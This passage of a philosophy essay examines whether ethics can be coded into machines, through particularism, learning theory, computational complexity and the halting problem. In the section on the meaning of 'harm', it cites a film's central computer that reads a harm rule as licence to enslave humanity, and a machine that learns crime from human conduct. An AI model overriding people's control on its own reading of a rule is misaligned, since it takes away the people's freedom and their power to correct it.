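Dancy's view, called particularism, goes further. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book from Ben usually gives Ann a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from a library. A defender of principles will add "unless it was stolen" to the rule. Dancy replies that such additions may never end, and that people can judge well without a complete list of them.

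In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that wrong acts must share some pattern, however complicated, that we could describe without moral words. We learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and we mostly agree when we apply it to new cases. If there were no such pattern, they argued, we could not use the examples to judge new cases.

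Learning theory lets us put numbers on this. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives a standard formula for how many examples a learner needs:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ).

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, one of which must be correct. With n randomly chosen examples, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of getting at most a fraction ε of new cases wrong.

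Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe every case, and that ε and δ are both 0.05. One learner considers only rules such as "an act is wrong if it has features 3 and 8 and lacks feature 11". There are 3²⁰ such rules, about 3.5 billion, and 500 examples are enough. Another learner considers every possible way of dividing the cases into right and wrong. For this learner the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, although only about a million different cases exist. Anyone who learns from a few hundred examples must therefore favour some patterns from the start.

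This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because children learn moral words from far fewer than a million examples. But it doesn't show that anyone could state the pattern, and McDowell can say that the shared tendency to favour some patterns is what he meant by a shared sense of how to go on. The calculation also assumes that somebody has already chosen the 20 features, a task Herman assigned to moral training.

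A machine that learned moral judgments from examples could help settle the question. Its trained network is a finite program, so if its verdicts matched those of good judges in new and strange cases, McDowell would be wrong to claim that no finite code could match them. He could still be right that no one can write the code as principles that a person could understand and apply. Dancy could point out that the machine, like his good judge, works without stated principles.

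The evidence from machines so far is weaker than that. A network that fits its training examples may have only memorized the answers. Success on similar cases can also mislead, as it did with the language model that cooperated in every game. And the examples are usually sentences written by people who have already picked out what matters.

### Should "harm" have a fixed meaning?

Any written moral rule contains words such as "harm" or "use", which a machine has to interpret. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that every available way of interpreting them goes wrong.

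If programmers give the terms fixed meanings, the machine behaves mechanically. In Arvan's example from the film *I, Robot*, a robot at a car crash saves a man instead of a child because the man's chance of survival is slightly higher. If programmers leave the meanings loose, the machine can exploit that looseness. In the same film, the central computer interprets the rule against allowing harm to humans as a reason to enslave humanity for its own good. If the machine learns the meanings from how people behave, it will also learn from their thefts and murders, and may commit such crimes more effectively than people do.

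Scenes from a film are weak evidence, and a programmer could respond to the first one by adding a rule that gives children priority. Arvan answers that any strict definition would give the wrong result in some cases, because people don't understand moral terms strictly. This answer is close to McDowell's claim, and whether it is right depends on whether McDowell's claim is.

The objection to learned meanings is easier to answer. A machine that learns from people's judgments rather than their conduct need not learn to steal, because even most thieves would agree that theft is wrong. It would still pick up any prejudice that most of those people shared.

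Arvan proposes that people settle what moral terms mean by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another, and that machines could do this more reliably than we do. The meaning of "harm" would then be a result of the procedure instead of an input to it, and the machine would be following something closer to a social contract than to a moral rule.

### How long would a verdict take?

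Suppose Ann has one free evening and four things she could do: drive Ben to the airport, lend Carla the car, cook for a sick neighbour and phone her mother. She has to do at least one of them, and can do each at most once. A consequentialist wants the plan with the best outcome. Stenseke simplifies the task by assuming that an oracle instantly gives the value of any plan.

If the order makes no difference, she has 4 plans with one action, 6 with two, 4 with three and 1 with all four, or 15 altogether. But order can matter, because she can't drive Ben if she has already lent Carla the car. Counting each order as a separate plan gives 4, 12, 24 and 24, so the oracle has to value 64 plans. The last column of the table assumes that it can value a billion plans a second.

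| Possible actions | Plans if order makes no difference | Plans if order matters | Time to check all the ordered plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 64 | Under a millionth of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | A hundredth of a second |
| 15 | 32,767 | 3.6 trillion | An hour |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 billion billion | 210 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would finish 20 actions in eleven weeks but would need more than a million years for 25.

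Ann may not have to check every plan. If her actions didn't affect one another, she could judge each one separately and do all the good ones. But if the values of combinations follow no pattern, any plan she skips could be the best.

Real agents also have no oracle and must predict the consequences themselves. One common method is to draw a network of causes and effects and calculate the probability of each event. In general this calculation is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would also provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found any. Even guaranteeing an approximate answer is NP-hard. Stenseke also considers a kindergarten with more children than carers, where unwatched children keep moving. Working out how to divide the carers' attention to minimise mischief belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

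Duties look easier to follow as a procedure. A machine with a stored response for every situation needs only one step once it recognises the situation, but someone must first work out all the responses. Stenseke examines three versions of the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like to be treated.

- **Use my own preferences.** With two possible acts and five preferences, this takes 10 checks. But a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there.
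- **Use everyone else's preferences.** With the same two acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, this takes 80 billion checks, and the machine must know what all those people want.
- **Apply the rule as I would want others to apply it.** This version avoids the judge's mistake, but nobody can count its steps without a full account of how people think and what they expect of one another.

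Logic also has limits, as the search for contradictions in Olson's system showed. Stenseke cites a logic of permissions and obligations that is fast but can express only simple rules.

Virtue ethics shifts most of the work to training. A practised person or a trained network may respond at once, but only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Stenseke illustrates the risk with a method that predicts sun or rain on each of three days. Any such method gets every day right in exactly one of the eight possible weather sequences and every day wrong in exactly one other. Similarly, someone who learned courage from one set of dangers has no guarantee of responding well to the next.

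Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is true if "perfect" means finding the best answer in every possible case, but no person does that either. The results concern the worst cases, whereas a machine with only four options can check all 64 plans. They are a bigger problem for theories that require the best act than for those that require only a permissible one. But Stenseke warns against ranking the theories by difficulty, because a duty to act on terms that others could accept requires working out what others will do and want, just as consequentialism does.

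### A robot and a repentant engineer

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a moral decision that no program can always get right, however long it takes. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch and hands over the full code. A robot must decide whether to let her go. It should keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The code contains all the information needed to determine which act is right.

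Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

1. Suppose that a program H always did. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish if it ran on its own text. If it would, D runs forever. If not, D stops.
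2. Run D on its own text. D finishes exactly if it doesn't finish, so H cannot exist.
3. Now take any program B and any input for it. Write switch software that reads a signal and runs B for as many steps as the signal has digits. If B has finished by then, the software sends the train towards the workers. If not, it keeps the train on the safe track.
4. This software always responds quickly. It is dangerous for some signal exactly if B eventually finishes.
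5. A robot that could always tell whether such software is safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So in some cases the robot either makes the wrong decision or never reaches one. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that these cases might be rare, and they deliberately leave open whether a human guard could do better. They also worry that a government could cite the theorem as an excuse for war crimes that its autonomous weapons committed.

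The undecidable question here is whether the software is safe, which is not a moral question. The rule "release her if the software is safe" is clear, and an insurance company that wanted to know whether the switch was safe would face the same problem. People also have ways of acting well when they can't find out the facts. A court that presumes innocence doesn't need to know the truth about every defendant, and the robot could let the engineer go but refuse to install her software until she supplied a proof of its safety that a theorem prover could check. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that the makers of intelligent machines provide such proofs. But they define moral behaviour by the facts and not by what the robot could know, so by their definition the presumption of innocence is a moral failure whenever a guilty person goes free.

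### A standard without a method

In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales argued that a moral theory can specify what makes acts right without including a method for identifying them. The shortest route through 30 towns is the one with the fewest miles, even if no driver can find it. Similarly, an act could be right because it has the best consequences, even if nobody can calculate them. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all offered the principle of utility as a standard rather than a strict procedure for making decisions.

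This is a good reply to the results about computing time and to the case of the engineer. It also helps a utilitarian answer Anscombe's objection, since Ann's remark to Carla has the same consequences whatever we call it. It helps a Kantian less, because a universal law test has to be applied to a maxim, so it needs the right description even as a standard. *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and Relevant Descriptions* applies the distinction between standards and methods to Kant's universal law and humanity formulas.

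Stenseke is less willing to give up on methods and proposes that a theory meant to guide action should only give its followers problems they have the time and knowledge to solve. Otherwise we can't tell whether someone who caused harm acted wrongly or was unable to do the calculation. A defender of Bales can accept this limit on methods but not on standards. If a doctor has two minutes to choose a drug and picks the wrong one, we may not blame her, but a different drug was still the right choice.

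Bales's reply creates a serious problem for anyone who wants a program. A machine needs a way to decide, so its builder must write a method that the theory doesn't contain, perhaps a set of rules of thumb. The builder then has to show that these rules come close to the theory's standard. With four possible actions, a tester can compare the rules' choice with all 64 plans. With 20 actions there are too many plans to compare, so the rules can't be tested this way in the cases where they are most needed. The finished program would also leave out the theory's reasons, as does the rule-utilitarian program that could pass for a Kantian one.

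In *Formalizing ethical principles within AI systems*, Poszler, Portmann and Lütge (2024) interviewed 12 experts from philosophy, AI and the cognitive sciences about translating ethical principles into code. They grouped the arguments for and against it into practical, societal and epistemic ones, and combined the experts' recommendations into a framework for companies, industry governance and academic research. Twelve interviews can't show how common any of these views is, but the societal arguments deserve more attention than they usually get in philosophers' debates about codes and rules. When a nurse misjudges what would harm a patient, a colleague may disagree and act differently, whereas a manufacturer that fixes the meaning of "harm" in a care robot's code settles the question for every patient the robot looks after.
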